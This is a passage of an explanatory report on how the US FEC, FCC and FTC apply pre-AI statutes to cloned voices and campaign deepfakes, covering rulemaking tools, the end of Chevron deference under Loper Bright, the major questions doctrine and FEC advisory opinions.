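# How US agencies handle AI questions their statutes did not foresee

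## The agencies, their statutes and the tools they can use

US federal agencies apply laws that Congress wrote, and many of those laws are older than the technology people now ask about. Artificial intelligence (AI) has raised a series of questions about how such laws apply. For example, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricted calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. A cloned human voice that composes its sentences during the call is not a recording, and because Congress did not define "artificial," the statute's wording does not settle whether that term covers it. The sound comes from a machine, which suggests that it does. But a caller that can hold a conversation has little in common with the recorded sales pitches that annoyed people in 1991.

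The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, ruled in February 2024 that the Act's limits on calls using an "artificial" voice cover AI-generated voices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024). The ruling matters for political campaigns as well as telemarketers. A Republican operative interviewed for Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) expected AI agents to phone voters and try to win them over.

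### Synthetic media in the 2026 campaigns

A cloned voice is one form of synthetic media, which is audio, images or video generated or altered with AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that realistically shows a person saying or doing something they did not. Plenty of synthetic media deceives nobody. For example, *Democrats eye 2027 crackdown on AI in election ads* (Axios, 2026) describes how Jesse Jackson Jr., a House candidate in Illinois, used AI to strengthen the voice of an endorser whose vocal cords throat cancer had damaged. The article also describes deepfake videos from the Senate Republicans' campaign committee in which two Democrats recite written comments. Other campaigns invented the words as well as the footage. *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) describes a video that Representative Derrick Van Orden posted, in which an AI-generated version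 of the Democratic challenger, Rebecca Cooke, promises to profit from corruption, something Cooke had never said.

Spending on AI-made political ads rose sharply in the 2026 election cycle. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, reported 33 such ads and about $20 million in spending by May 2026, then at least 164 ads and just under $80 million by early September, in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). The project found the ads by following news reports, searching for ads with AI disclaimers and having its staff look for AI visuals. By mid-October it had counted 220 ads and more than $137 million in spending across 34 states, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. Spending in the whole 2024 cycle was under $50,000. Nine days after the November election,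 Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, cited a total of $187 million from the journalism site Poynter, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure.

These totals are minimums, since coders miss ads whose AI content is hard to see. They are also a poor measure of deception, because the dollars are estimates of what sponsors spent to run the ads, and an ad counts whether AI faked an opponent's speech or only touched up a crowd. Disclosure is easier to measure. Greenwood reported that only 27 percent of the ads in the October count carried a label disclosing the use of AI. No federal law requires a label, but 28 to 30 states do, depending on the count.

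### Why the questions land on agencies

An agency has only the powers that Congress gave it, as the Supreme Court said in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). So when a new technology arrives, the agency's lawyers have to find a provision in its existing statutes that covers the technology, or conclude that none does.

Congress could settle these questions for the agencies by amending their statutes, but it seldom does so quickly. The Congressional Research Service listed a dozen bills on deepfakes and AI in federal campaigns from the Congress of 2023 and 2024. A Senate committee approved one of them, and none became law. As Walker noted, there was still no federal standard for campaign deepfakes in October 2026. Congress can act when the harm is narrow and nobody defends it, but most uses of AI have no statute like the Take It Down Act of 2025, which required online platforms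 to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-made ones.

Meanwhile the old law stays in force. Companies keep asking whether their products are legal under it, and anyone with an interest in the matter may formally petition an agency to write a rule. The agency has to respond, even if only to refuse.

### Three kinds of silence

A statute is silent on a technology when it neither names nor clearly includes or excludes it. This covers three different situations, and an agency's options depend heavily on which one it is in.

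The most common tool is a general word in the statute, such as "artificial" or "deceptive", that may or may not cover the new technology. An agency that applies such a word to AI maintains that it is not adding to the law. If cloned voices are "artificial", for example, the 1991 Act has covered them since it took effect, even though nobody was making calls with them then. A court can disagree, and since 2024 judges have interpreted the statute for themselves without deferring to the agency.

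Sometimes Congress left a gap on purpose and explicitly gave the agency power to fill it, which lawyers call express delegation. In the 1991 Act, Congress told the FCC to write regulations carrying out its limits on calls. In another statute, it allowed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to write rules defining particular business practices as unfair or deceptive. An agency that uses this kind of power makes new law within limits, and court disputes are usually about where those limits lie and whether the agency gave good reasons.

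Gaps in a statute are hardest to work around when Congress never gave the agency authority over the subject. Federal election law requires many campaign ads to state who paid for them, but it does not require them to tell viewers that AI made the pictures. Campaigns are generally free to make their own management decisions, including which technology to use. The Congressional Research Service concluded from the discussion at a public meeting in September 2024 that a majority of the Federal Election Commission (FEC) believed the agency had no authority to issue broader rules on AI. If that majority is right, careful drafting will not help, because only Congress can grant the authority.

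When a statute does not mention a technology, much of the dispute is over whether its general terms cover that technology or Congress left it unregulated. For example, election law forbids certain fraudulent misrepresentations, which might include a fake video of a candidate, but the video might equally be an advertising technique that Congress left alone. FEC commissioners disagreed on this point.

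### The three agencies

The FEC administers the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971, the main law on money in federal elections. The act covers requests for campaign money, ads that urge people to vote for or against a federal candidate, and some ads that merely refer to one shortly before an election. The commission has six seats, no more than three of which may go to members of one party. Rules, advisory opinions and enforcement actions all need four votes, so neither party can act alone. Republican sponsors paid for 81 percent of the AI ads in the October count and Democrats for 12 percent, so any limit on those ads would, for now, mostly affect Republicans and would need votes from Republican commissioners to pass.

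Four is also the FEC's quorum, the number of members it needs in order to act. The FEC lost its quorum in the spring of 2025 and went through the 2026 midterm elections with two members, both Democrats. In July a Republican and a Democrat from the House brought it a request about AI, CBS News reported in *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026). With two members, the FEC could not hold a meeting, Greenwood (2026) notes in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*. It could still publish campaign finance reports and flag errors in them. Greenwood (2026) reports in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* that by December more than 300 enforcement matters had piled up, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. The Senate was due to vote on two Republican nominees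 on the evening of December 7. If confirmed, they would bring the FEC to exactly four members, so any decision that requires four votes would have to be unanimous.

The FCC regulates interstate communication by radio, television, telephone, satellite and cable under the Communications Act of 1934, which includes the 1991 limits on automated calls. Because the FCC licenses broadcast stations, it can place duties on the station that airs a political ad, while the FEC deals with the campaign that paid for it. The FCC has far less authority over a video that a campaign posts on social media. The commission has five seats, at most three for one party. Three members make a quorum and a majority of those voting decides, so the president's party can normally win a vote by itself. The FCC lacked a quorum for part of June 2025, until a new commissioner joined.

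The FTC's statute has the broadest language of the three. The Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914, as later amended, lets the agency police "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, whatever the technology. Banks, most nonprofits and telephone companies acting as carriers are largely outside its authority. So, ordinarily, is a deepfake of a candidate, because a campaign ad sells nothing. The FTC also has five seats, of which one party can hold at most three, but its quorum is a majority of the members in office, so it can keep working with very few. After President Trump removed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, the FTC went on issuing orders and policies with only Republican members, whereas the same number of empty seats would have stopped the FEC.

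### Rules with and without public comment

All three agencies work under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It separates rules, which govern future conduct and usually apply to a whole class of people, from orders, which settle particular matters. The default procedure for making rules is notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites anyone to respond in writing. It must then consider the responses and publish the final rule with an explanation, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. A court may strike down a rule if the agency fails to address a serious objection. In 1975, Congress added further steps for most of the FTC's consumer protection rules.

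The Act exempts interpretive rules, general statements of policy and rules about an agency's own procedure from notice and comment. An agency can also skip the comment stage for good cause, such as an emergency. These exemptions can save time, since notice and comment often takes a year or more. However, a rule that has gone through the full procedure can create a new duty, while interpretive rules and policy statements can only explain existing duties or describe what the agency plans to do about them.

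As a rough test, a document is a legislative rule if the agency could punish a company for violating it even when the company has not violated the statute itself. In that case, the agency should have sought public comment before issuing it. Courts apply tests like this regardless of what the agency calls the document. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), a federal appeals court threw out guidance from the Environmental Protection Agency because it bound companies and state regulators in practice and the agency had never put it out for comment.

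### The tools and whom they bind

The cloned voice is a convenient way to see how the tools differ. Imagine that the FCC had not yet ruled on it.

The strongest tool would be a **legislative rule**, a regulation that creates binding duties under authority from Congress. For example, the FCC might require every caller using AI to say so in the first few seconds. After notice and comment, the rule would bind every caller it covers. It would also bind the FCC, which would have to repeat the procedure to change it.

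An **interpretive rule** is a published statement of what the agency thinks existing law already means, here that "artificial" includes cloned voices. It does not bind anyone outside the agency, and a caller can argue in court that the FCC has misread the Act. But it does give fair warning, which makes it harder for callers to claim surprise later.

In a **policy statement**, an agency describes how it intends to use its discretion. For example, the FCC could announce that it would prioritize enforcement against cloned-voice calls aimed at elderly people. The statement would impose no new duty on callers, and the FCC could depart from it in a given case if it explained why.

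The FCC usually interprets its statutes by **declaratory ruling**, an order that settles how existing law applies. The Administrative Procedure Act permits agencies to issue such orders to end a controversy or remove uncertainty. Because the ruling is formally an order, the notice-and-comment requirement for rules does not apply, though the FCC commonly asks for comments anyway. The FCC can enforce the law against callers on the basis of its ruling, but since a 2025 Supreme Court decision, a trial judge hearing an enforcement suit decides independently whether the FCC's reading is correct.

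An agency can also bring a case against one caller instead of issuing a general statement. The resulting order binds that caller, and everyone else has to infer what it means for them.

An **advisory opinion** is an agency's answer to one party about whether that party's planned conduct is lawful. It imposes no obligations on anyone else, and its value depends on whether the agency has to stand by it. A **safe harbor** provides that assurance by legally protecting a party that relies on stated guidance in good faith. Congress wrote one into the Federal Election Campaign Act, so a campaign that follows an FEC advisory opinion in good faith is safe from penalties under the Act, and so is another campaign whose conduct is materially the same. An agency that offers a safe harbor on its own authority can promise only that it will not take action itself.

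With **interim non-enforcement**, an agency announces that it will not pursue certain violations for a time, or as long as companies meet certain conditions. The conduct remains illegal, and anyone else with a right to sue over it can still do so. This would matter for robocalls that use cloned voices, because people who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 a call under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. A robocaller that the FCC had promised not to pursue could still face a ruinous class action.

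## Finding authority in an old statute now that courts no longer defer

When an agency decides that an old statute covers AI, opponents can usually challenge the decision in court, and the result depends partly on how much weight judges give the agency's reading of the statute. From 1984 to 2024, judges gave it great weight under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a dispute over the Clean Air Act. Congress had required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of air pollution but had not settled whether a source was a whole plant or each piece of polluting equipment inside it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose the whole plant, which let a company install a dirtier boiler without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site.

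The Supreme Court upheld that choice using a two-step test. Judges were first to use the ordinary methods of interpretation to determine whether Congress had answered the precise question. If it had, its answer was final. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judges were then to ask only whether the agency's answer was permissible. An agency could therefore win with a reading that the judges themselves would have rejected, and it could later switch to another permissible reading.

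Courts justified deference by presuming that when Congress leaves a gap in a statute that an agency runs, it would rather have the agency fill the gap than a judge. They also attached conditions, generally requiring the agency to have reached its reading through notice and comment or a formal hearing, so a letter from its staff did not qualify.

### The best reading

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* by six votes to three. The case concerned a rule that made fishing boats pay for the observers they were required to carry, but the justices agreed to decide only whether to keep *Chevron*. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires a reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law." Judges now determine the single best reading of a statute themselves and no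 longer accept an agency's reading just because it is reasonable.

Roberts rejected the presumption behind *Chevron* because ambiguity is often an accident. A legislator may have written carelessly or never thought of the question. Ambiguity about AI is nearly always accidental. Congress did not leave the word "artificial" undefined in 1991 to let the FCC settle the legal status of voice cloning, so the missing definition gives the FCC no special say.

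The Court also described a statute's meaning as fixed when Congress enacts it, but that does not rule out applying a law of 1914 or 1991 to a generative model. The phrase comes from *Wisconsin Central v. United States* (2018), and the same sentence in that opinion allows for new applications as the world changes. The opinion's example was "money," which always means a medium of exchange, though the things people use as one may vary. So the FCC has to show that "artificial," as people understood it in 1991, describes a cloned voice, but not that anyone in 1991 had cloned voices in mind.

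Court decisions that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron* remain binding after *Loper Bright*, because reliance on *Chevron* is not by itself a reason to overrule them. Judges also still defer to agencies on facts and policy choices.

The Court's treatment of delegation is more useful to an agency with a new problem. The plainest form is express delegation, as in one of the Court's examples, where Congress exempted companions of the elderly and infirm from federal wage law and let the Secretary of Labor define the exemption's terms by regulation. Congress can also delegate by directing an agency to fill in the details of a scheme, or by using an elastic word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable." In each case, judges check the limits of the delegation and the agency's reasoning, but the agency makes the choice.

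### "Artificial voice" under three sets of rules

The standard of review can affect whether the phrase "artificial or prerecorded voice" in the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 covers AI voices. Suppose a telemarketer uses an AI agent that speaks in a cloned voice and answers questions. The FCC rules that the voice is "artificial," and the telemarketer challenges the ruling in court.

Under *Chevron*, the telemarketer would have stressed that the voice can hold a conversation, and the FCC would have stressed that a machine produces it. A court that found both arguments reasonable would have called the phrase ambiguous and upheld the FCC. It would also have upheld an FCC ruling that a voice able to hold a conversation falls outside the Act, and new commissioners could have switched between the two positions.

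The statute neither defines "artificial" nor delegates the question to the FCC, so under *Loper Bright* a judge has to choose between the two readings. The FCC has the stronger case, because "artificial" would add nothing to "prerecorded" if it covered only recordings. However, if the judge agrees, that reading becomes the meaning of the statute, and a later commission cannot reverse it. If the judge disagrees, the FCC cannot fix the problem with a better-drafted rule and has to ask Congress to amend the statute.

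Finally, if Congress had written "an artificial voice, as defined by regulations of the Commission," the FCC could, for example, include a telemarketer's cloned voice and exclude the synthetic speech of a person who has lost the ability to talk. That line would be hard to defend as the best reading of "artificial," since the same software might produce both voices. But as a definition under delegated power, it would only need to stay within the outer limits of the phrase and be supported by good reasons.

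The real Act falls between the last two versions. It has no definition clause, but it authorizes the FCC to write implementing rules and grant certain exemptions. In 2024 the FCC proposed to exempt AI-assisted calls made by people with speech or hearing disabilities, unless the calls contain telemarketing or advertising (Scott, Rupy, Delacourt and colleagues, *Federal Communications Commission Proposes New Rules for AI-Generated Calls and Texts*, 2024).

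### How much respect a first reading can earn

Judges who interpret a statute for themselves may still give weight to the agency's view, under a standard from *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944) that lawyers call Skidmore respect. The weight depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the matter, how sound its reasoning is, how consistent the view is with its earlier and later statements, and anything else that gives the view "power to persuade, if lacking power to control." In *Loper Bright* the Court added that a view may be especially useful if the agency adopted it around the time Congress passed the statute and has kept to it since, or if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

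An agency's reading of a statute cannot be long-standing when it concerns a new technology. The FCC's ruling on cloned voices came 33 years after the Act it interpreted. *Loper Bright* cites a 1944 case in which the justices gave little weight to an official's view because it had "hardly seasoned" into settled practice. A first statement about deepfakes has had no time to become settled practice, and it also lacks the support a reading gains when people have organized their affairs around it.

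Craig (2025), in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, found that this kind of reliance mattered in cases about the 1991 Act. The Act protects "residential" telephone subscribers, and defendants argued that people with cell phones do not qualify. The FCC had long treated them as residential, and the courts Craig studied were unwilling to upset a reading that so many people relied on. One judge in Ohio expressly gave the FCC's view Skidmore respect. The FCC therefore kept a reading that applied an old word to a newer technology, but that reading was well established before the courts examined it.

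Still, this argument against new readings is weaker than it seems. An agency's first statement on a subject can't be inconsistent with an earlier position, as a reversal is. An agency may even be able to claim a steady practice. The FTC, for example, has applied "deceptive" to radio, television and websites in turn, and can present an AI case as one more instance. A new reading can also be as thorough and well reasoned as an old one.

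An agency's expertise also helps, but only with the technical part of the question. The FCC knows more than a judge about how callers generate and transmit synthetic speech, but not about what "artificial" meant in 1991. An agency that wants courts to give weight to its expertise should therefore set out the technical facts in its ruling and explain why the legal answer depends on them.

Skidmore respect is unlikely to help an agency much in any case. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) examined 91 lower-court decisions from the 14 months after *Loper Bright*. In 49 of them, the judges looked for the best reading of a statute that delegated no discretion. Of those 49 cases, agencies won eight of the 15 in which judges considered at least one Skidmore factor (53 percent) and 19 of the 34 in which they considered none (56 percent). The numbers are small, and judges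 may turn to Skidmore mainly when a case is close, so the comparison could hide some benefit. Skidmore also carries a risk, because in a handful of cases judges used the factors against the agency, for instance because it had departed from its past practice.

### The FCC's defeat on net neutrality

This happened to the FCC in one of the most prominent early cases under the new test. Net neutrality rules stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The FCC can impose them on a "telecommunications service," which carries heavy duties like those of a telephone company, but not on an "information service." The Telecommunications Act of 1996 defines both terms but does not expressly place broadband in either. The FCC treated internet access as an information service until 2015, when it reclassified it as a telecommunications service under President Obama. It reversed itself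 under President Trump in 2018 and again under President Biden in 2024. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., had applied *Chevron* and upheld both the 2015 and 2018 orders, although they contradicted each other.

In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, in *In re MCP No. 185*, set aside the FCC's 2024 order. Noting that they no longer owed the agency deference, the judges interpreted the statute's text themselves. The 1996 Act defines an information service as the "offering of a capability" for doing various things with information, including "retrieving" it. The court consulted 1990s dictionaries on the word "capability" and concluded that a company connecting its customers to Netflix's servers offers them that capability.

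The FCC objected that the same logic would turn an ordinary telephone line into an information service, because callers obtain information from one another. The judges answered that "information" in the Act means data in a stored or recorded form, which does not include what a friend tells you on the phone. They also relied on a passage of the 1996 Act that favors leaving the internet largely unregulated, and they gave weight to the FCC's own rulings from soon after the Act, which had stayed the same for years.

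The decision also limits how far agencies can rely on past wins. In 2005 the Supreme Court deferred to a 2002 FCC ruling on cable internet, and the internet providers argued that this precedent settled the matter in their favor. The Sixth Circuit disagreed, holding that *Loper Bright* preserves only the earlier court's approval of the "specific agency action" before it, which was the 2002 ruling. This helped the FCC on that point, though the agency still lost the case. But by the same reasoning, an agency that won a *Chevron* case about one technology cannot use that win as binding precedent for a different order about AI.

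Unless another court disagrees, a future commission that wants net neutrality on this legal basis will need Congress to authorize it. An agency that changed its position on AI with each new president would risk the same outcome. The first court to find a best reading would end the changes, and it might not choose the agency's reading at the time.

### Comparing the three rulemaking powers

Goodwin and Holm found that agencies do best where judges read a statute as granting discretion, so it matters exactly what Congress told each agency to do.

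| Agency | Words of the grant | What the words allow |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | Rules that "define with specificity acts or practices which are unfair or deceptive" | Deciding which commercial practices fall under the statute's central ban |
| FCC, on automated calls | "shall prescribe regulations to implement the requirements of this subsection" | Working out the details of limits that Congress already set |
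| FEC | Rules "necessary to carry out the provisions of this Act" | Choosing the means of applying provisions that already exist |

The FTC has the strongest legal position of the three agencies. Congress told it to define unfair or deceptive practices, which is the clearest kind of delegation described in *Loper Bright*, and that category is broad enough to cover any commercial use of AI. The FTC's rules may also include requirements meant to prevent the practices they define. But the definitions must be specific, and a rule against "deceptive AI" in general would not be. The FTC must also have reason to believe that a practice is prevalent before it proposes a rule, and it must follow the longer procedure that Congress added in 1975, which makes its process the most laborious of the three. Since 1994, Congress has also limited "unfair" practices to those that cause substantial injury, that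 consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and whose benefits do not outweigh the harm.

The FCC's power to "implement" is narrower, because its regulations carry out requirements that Congress has already set. In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck down an FCC rule because it added conditions to the consent that the robocall statute requires. The FCC has a second source of authority, because Congress also told it to set "technical and procedural standards" for systems that transmit artificial or prerecorded voice messages. Those messages must already begin by identifying the caller, and the FCC's 2024 proposal that callers also disclose an AI voice at the start fits fairly well with that duty.

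The same proposal would also have callers disclose AI-written text messages when asking for consent. Texts contain no voice, so for this requirement the FCC would have to rely on the Act's separate limits on automatic dialing. Scott and colleagues expected disputes over the FCC's claim of authority after *Loper Bright*.

The FEC's power appears the widest because it covers the whole Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971, but it gives the agency the least discretion. The FEC can carry out only the Act's existing provisions, and none of them concerns AI. Its lawyers could argue that "necessary" is a flexible word, and *Loper Bright* does give a statute containing the words "appropriate and necessary" as an example of flexible language. That would support some discretion over means, such as where a required disclaimer has to appear on an AI-generated ad, but it would be a poor basis for deciding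 what counts as a fraudulent misrepresentation.

The FTC's 2024 ban on most noncompete agreements, which stop workers from joining a competitor, shows the risk of relying on a general grant of authority. The agency based the ban on a short clause that lets it make rules to carry out its statute, rather than on its power to define unfair or deceptive practices. A federal judge in Pennsylvania thought the FTC probably had the authority, but a month later a federal judge in Texas held that it did not and set the ban aside.

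### Major questions

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims authority over a matter of vast economic and political significance needs more than the best reading of its statute. It must point to clear authorization from Congress, and vague or modest words are not enough. The Supreme Court first used the name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it held that the EPA could not use the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal. In 2023 it used the doctrine against President Biden's plan to cancel student debt. The justices disagree about whether the doctrine is an extra hurdle or only a commonsense way of reading a statute in context, a difference that matters to an agency whose reading is good but not obvious.

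The Court did not change the doctrine in 2025. That June, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, it rejected a claim that Congress had given the FCC too much power over the fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service. *Loper Bright* protects delegations only within constitutional limits, so the ruling removed one way to challenge broad grants of authority, at least for now.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court considered the major questions doctrine in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs under an emergency powers statute that allows the president to "regulate … importation." The Court held 6–3 that these words do not authorize tariffs, based on the meaning of "regulate" and the statutory context (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Chief Justice Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, but only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney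 Barrett joined those parts of his opinion (*The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, The Regulatory Review, 2026). The other three justices in the majority reached the same outcome without it.

Lower courts remain bound by the 2022 test. The doctrine may still have a majority after the 2026 split, because the three dissenters had all supported it in *West Virginia*. The split also shows that judges can reject a sweeping claim of power by reading the statute closely, without calling the question major.

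Few of the AI measures that agencies have tried look like major questions. When the FCC applied an existing restriction on calls to cloned voices, it did not claim a new field to govern. An agency that tried to license AI models under the word "unfair" would look much more like it was doing so. Cases between these two are hard because the major questions doctrine has no fixed threshold. When a Sixth Circuit panel put the net neutrality order on hold in August 2024, it called the issue "likely a major question" but cited no test that would tell an agency in advance where such questions begin. Because AI is constantly in the news, modest rules about it may look more significant than they are.

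### Old rules and new challengers

Three days after *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court gave challengers more time to sue over agency rules. *Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024) involved a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018 and objected to a 2011 rule on debit card fees. The general deadline for suing the federal government is six years. Most lower courts had counted from the date the agency issued the rule, so the truck stop's deadline would have passed before it opened. The Court held 6–3 that the six years begin when the rule first injures the person who sues.

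A company founded in 2026 to sell AI campaign tools could therefore challenge an election rule that has applied to its older competitors for decades, and the judge would interpret the statute without deferring to the agency. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson warned in dissent that the two decisions together would bring a flood of lawsuits.

The extension does not apply where Congress has set a separate deadline. Companies normally have 60 days to challenge an FCC order or an FTC consumer protection rule directly, while FEC rules fall under the six-year limit. But the 60-day deadline protects FCC orders less than it used to, because under *McLaughlin v. McKesson* (2025) a company that missed it can still contest the agency's reading of the statute when sued.

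### How agencies have fared since 2024

Craig collected the 111 federal appeals court decisions that cited *Loper Bright* in its first six months, along with 121 district court decisions from that period that seriously engaged with it. Courts blocked, struck down or sent back the rule in 31 of 37 decisions on direct challenges to new rules, or 84 percent. Agencies did much better with orders, which include permits and enforcement actions. Courts fully upheld 54 orders and rejected 22 at least in part, a success rate of 71 percent.

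The figure for rules probably overstates the effect of the new test. Several decisions could concern the same rule, and Craig believes that courts would have rejected many of the rules under *Chevron* as well. Craig explains the gap by saying that orders mostly apply a statute day to day, while rules are more likely to take it in a new direction. If that is right, an agency cannot count on better odds by putting its view of AI in an order, because a first ruling on AI also takes the statute in a new direction.

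The later study by Goodwin and Holm is more informative for an agency looking for authority because it sorts its 91 cases by how the court resolved the question. It counts a win whenever the court accepted the agency's reading of the statute, even if the rule was struck down for another reason.

| How the court resolved the question | Cases | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier precedent settled it | 5 | 5 |
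| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The court chose the best reading, with no discretion | 49 | 27 (55%) |
| All cases | 91 | 52 (57%) |

For comparison, a 2017 study by the law professors Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker found that agencies won 77 percent of the time under *Chevron* and 56 percent under *Skidmore*. The agency win rate has therefore dropped about 20 points overall, to roughly what it was when courts declined to apply *Chevron*.

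The 89 percent figure is somewhat suspect because whether a word grants discretion is open to argument, and a judge who means to uphold an agency may be inclined to read the statute as granting it. Win rates are also a crude measure of a legal change, since the cases change along with the law. Agencies that expect a harder time in court write safer rules, and companies bring suits they would once have thought hopeless.

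Other counts are more favorable to the government. *How the Overturning of Chevron Affected Government Agencies*, a smaller study from Ohio State University, compared 173 decisions from before and after *Loper Bright* and found that the agency win rate rose by 8.5 percent. However, 45 of those cases came from the Board of Immigration Appeals, whose success rate rose more than the average. In January 2026 a Justice Department lawyer said that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, as Lucero (2026) reported in *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*. The department defends those agencies in court, so it has reason to stress its successes. Win rates also depend heavily on the mix of cases. Craig found that the government does better in criminal and prisoner cases, which have little to do with regulating new technology, than in civil ones.

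### Does the change hold back AI regulation?

In her dissent in *Loper Bright*, Justice Elena Kagan named the rules that will constrain the development of AI among the matters on which courts would now play a "commanding role." She argued for deference partly because agencies have expertise that judges lack. For example, the Food and Drug Administration has scientists who can work out when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under the law on biological drugs, and she doubted that many judges would feel confident trying. She added that agencies, unlike judges, answer to an elected president for their policy choices. A year later, Craig thought it worth watching whether the decision would hamper agencies that try to make 20th-century statutes work for 21st-century problems.

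AI makes Kagan's argument stronger in one respect. The technology changes within months and Congress has let many bills on it expire, so if agencies cannot adapt old statutes to AI, often no one will.

Defenders of *Loper Bright*, the decision that ended *Chevron* deference, reply that agencies can still adapt old statutes when Congress has given them a basis for doing so. Justice Gorsuch, in a separate opinion, pointed out that the Supreme Court had not deferred under *Chevron* since 2016 and that busy agencies had managed without it before the 1980s. The majority reasoned that judges can learn from an agency's expertise without being bound by its legal conclusions. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), a reply to Goodwin and Holm, treats agencies' lower win rate in court as good news, on the grounds that the decision was supposed to stop them from acting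 outside the authority Congress expressly gave them.

The reply is mostly convincing for the AI questions that agencies have faced so far. A fake celebrity endorsement that sells a useless product is deceptive on any reading of the FTC's statute, and the word "artificial" fairly easily covers a cloned voice. *Chevron* would have done little for the FEC, which has no provision on AI to interpret. Agencies have lost power mainly where their reading of a statute is plausible but not the best one. Under *Chevron*, they could have acted on that reading while Congress decided what to do. How much this matters depends on whether Congress writes new delegations, and it has written very few on AI.

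The loss of deference also constrains an agency that wants to regulate less. If the FCC declared that a conversational AI agent is not an "artificial voice," robocallers could no longer count on courts to accept that reading just because it was reasonable. The people they called could still sue and ask a judge to decide what Congress meant in 1991.

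## Answering one party: advisory opinions

A campaign with an AI-made ad ready to run has no time to wait for a court to decide what Congress meant, so it can ask the FEC for an advisory opinion. *Individualized Guidance in the Federal Bureaucracy* (2024), a draft report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, which studies how agencies work, cites similar advice programs at the Departments of Justice, Labor and State. The programs differ in how far the person who asks can rely on the answer. The Justice Department's opinions on foreign bribery, for example, create only a presumption that the conduct is legal, which prosecutors can try to rebut in court. An FEC opinion gives more protection because Congress wrote a safe harbor into election law.

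### How the FEC answers a question

Section 30108 of Title 52 of the U.S. Code, *Advisory opinions*, sets out the procedure, and the FEC describes its own practice in *The advisory opinion process*. Suppose a campaign plans a video in which a clone of its opponent's voice reads posts the opponent really wrote, much like the videos the Senate Republicans' campaign committee released. The campaign wants to know whether the video would break the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation. The FEC said in a 2024 interpretive rule that the ban applies whatever technology a campaign uses.

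Anyone may ask the FEC for an opinion, but only about their own activities. The campaign making the video can ask, but its opponent would have to file a complaint instead. A lawyer may send the request but must name the client, under the regulation on *Requests for advisory opinions*. A group with a wider concern can sometimes raise it by asking about something it plans to do itself. In March 2025, for example, the Campaign Legal Center (2025), a nonprofit that favors stricter campaign finance law, was worried about an executive order that made the legal opinions of the president and attorney general controlling for federal employees. It asked the FEC whether election law still authorized the center to file a particular complaint.

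The request must be in writing and describe all the relevant facts. The FEC's lawyers have ten days to decide whether it is complete, and they reject hypothetical questions, general questions of interpretation and questions about past conduct that the requester does not plan to continue. "May campaigns use deepfakes?" would be too general. The campaign with the cloned voice would need to supply the script, explain how it made the audio, and state where the video would run, who would pay for it and whether it would carry an AI label.

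The FEC then gives the request a number, publishes it and takes written comments for ten days. It also publishes its draft answers before the commissioners meet to vote, and the campaign's lawyers may attend the meeting to answer questions. This openness improves the answer, but it is a serious drawback for anyone planning a political attack, because the opponent would learn about the video weeks before it ran and could argue against it.

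The FEC has 60 days to answer after it receives a complete request, or 20 days if a candidate's campaign asks during the 60 days before the candidate's election. It informally tries to answer some other urgent requests within 30 days. For a request filed during a government shutdown, the FEC (2026) counts the time from the day it dockets the request after reopening. Section 30108 provides no remedy for a missed deadline, so silence from the FEC does not count as approval.

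If no draft gets the required four votes, the FEC's lawyers write to tell the requester that the commission could not approve an opinion, and the requester has no protection. A requester who expects a bad answer can withdraw the request any time before the commissioners approve an opinion. After that, a commissioner from the majority can move to reconsider, and four votes for the motion cancel the opinion.

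Anyone involved in the activity that an FEC advisory opinion covers can rely on it, and so can anyone whose own activity is "indistinguishable in all its material aspects." An opinion for one group can therefore change how other groups campaign. In 2024 the FEC told Texas Majority PAC, a Democratic group, that it could coordinate its door-to-door canvassing with candidates. Republican groups, including Elon Musk's America PAC, then used the opinion to coordinate with Donald Trump's campaign. The facts of an opinion on AI are harder to match. An opinion on a labeled clip of an AI clone reading real posts would not cover a clone reading a paraphrase, and might not cover the same clip without the label.

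### The protection Congress wrote, and its limits

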